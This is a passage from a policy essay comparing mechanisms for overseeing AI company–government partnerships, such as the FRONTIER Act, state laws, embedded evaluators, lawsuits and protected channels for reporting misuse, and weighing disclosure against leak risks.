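| FRONTIER Act | Mostly the commerce secretary | Labs' records on catastrophic risk | Audits, fees and the loss of some state rules |
| State laws | Congress or a federal court | Unclassified safety records and incidents | Overlapping rules |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab | Internal work, within agreed limits | More people who could leak secrets |
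| Lawsuits | Neither partner alone, though secrecy can end a case | Whatever a judge orders released | Long delays |

People who can see most of a partnership between an AI company and a government usually need permission from the company or the government. State officials and journalists don't need this permission, but they see little of the classified work.

Courts also need somebody to bring a case. Anthropic's lawsuits made the government explain its actions, but a lab colluding with officials would not sue them. The public-records lawsuit over the Pentagon's contracts is a better model, because the journalists and the nonprofit behind it did not need permission from the government or the companies. Congress could also require officials to get a judge's approval before using certain AI capabilities, as FISA does for wiretaps, though the Bush administration bypassed that law with the phone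 companies' help.

A serious objection to more oversight is that disclosure helps adversaries. For example, a foreign spy could use a list of employees with access to a model's weights to decide whom to recruit. That is a good reason to limit who sees such details, but not to restrict them to the executive. To detect political misuse, an overseer mostly needs to know who used a model and for what, which is safer to share than the weights. Davidson and colleagues propose giving sensitive information to auditors and to legislators from all major parties, and publishing redacted versions. This would still increase the risk of leaks, so it makes most sense for deployments that could do the most political damage, such as those that analyze data about a country's own citizens.

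The most promising approach is to let people with inside access report misuse through a channel that neither partner controls. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by letting verifiers refer violations to state attorneys general. Verifiers could not lawfully send classified evidence that way, so they would need a protected right to take it to a judge or to members of both parties on the intelligence committees.
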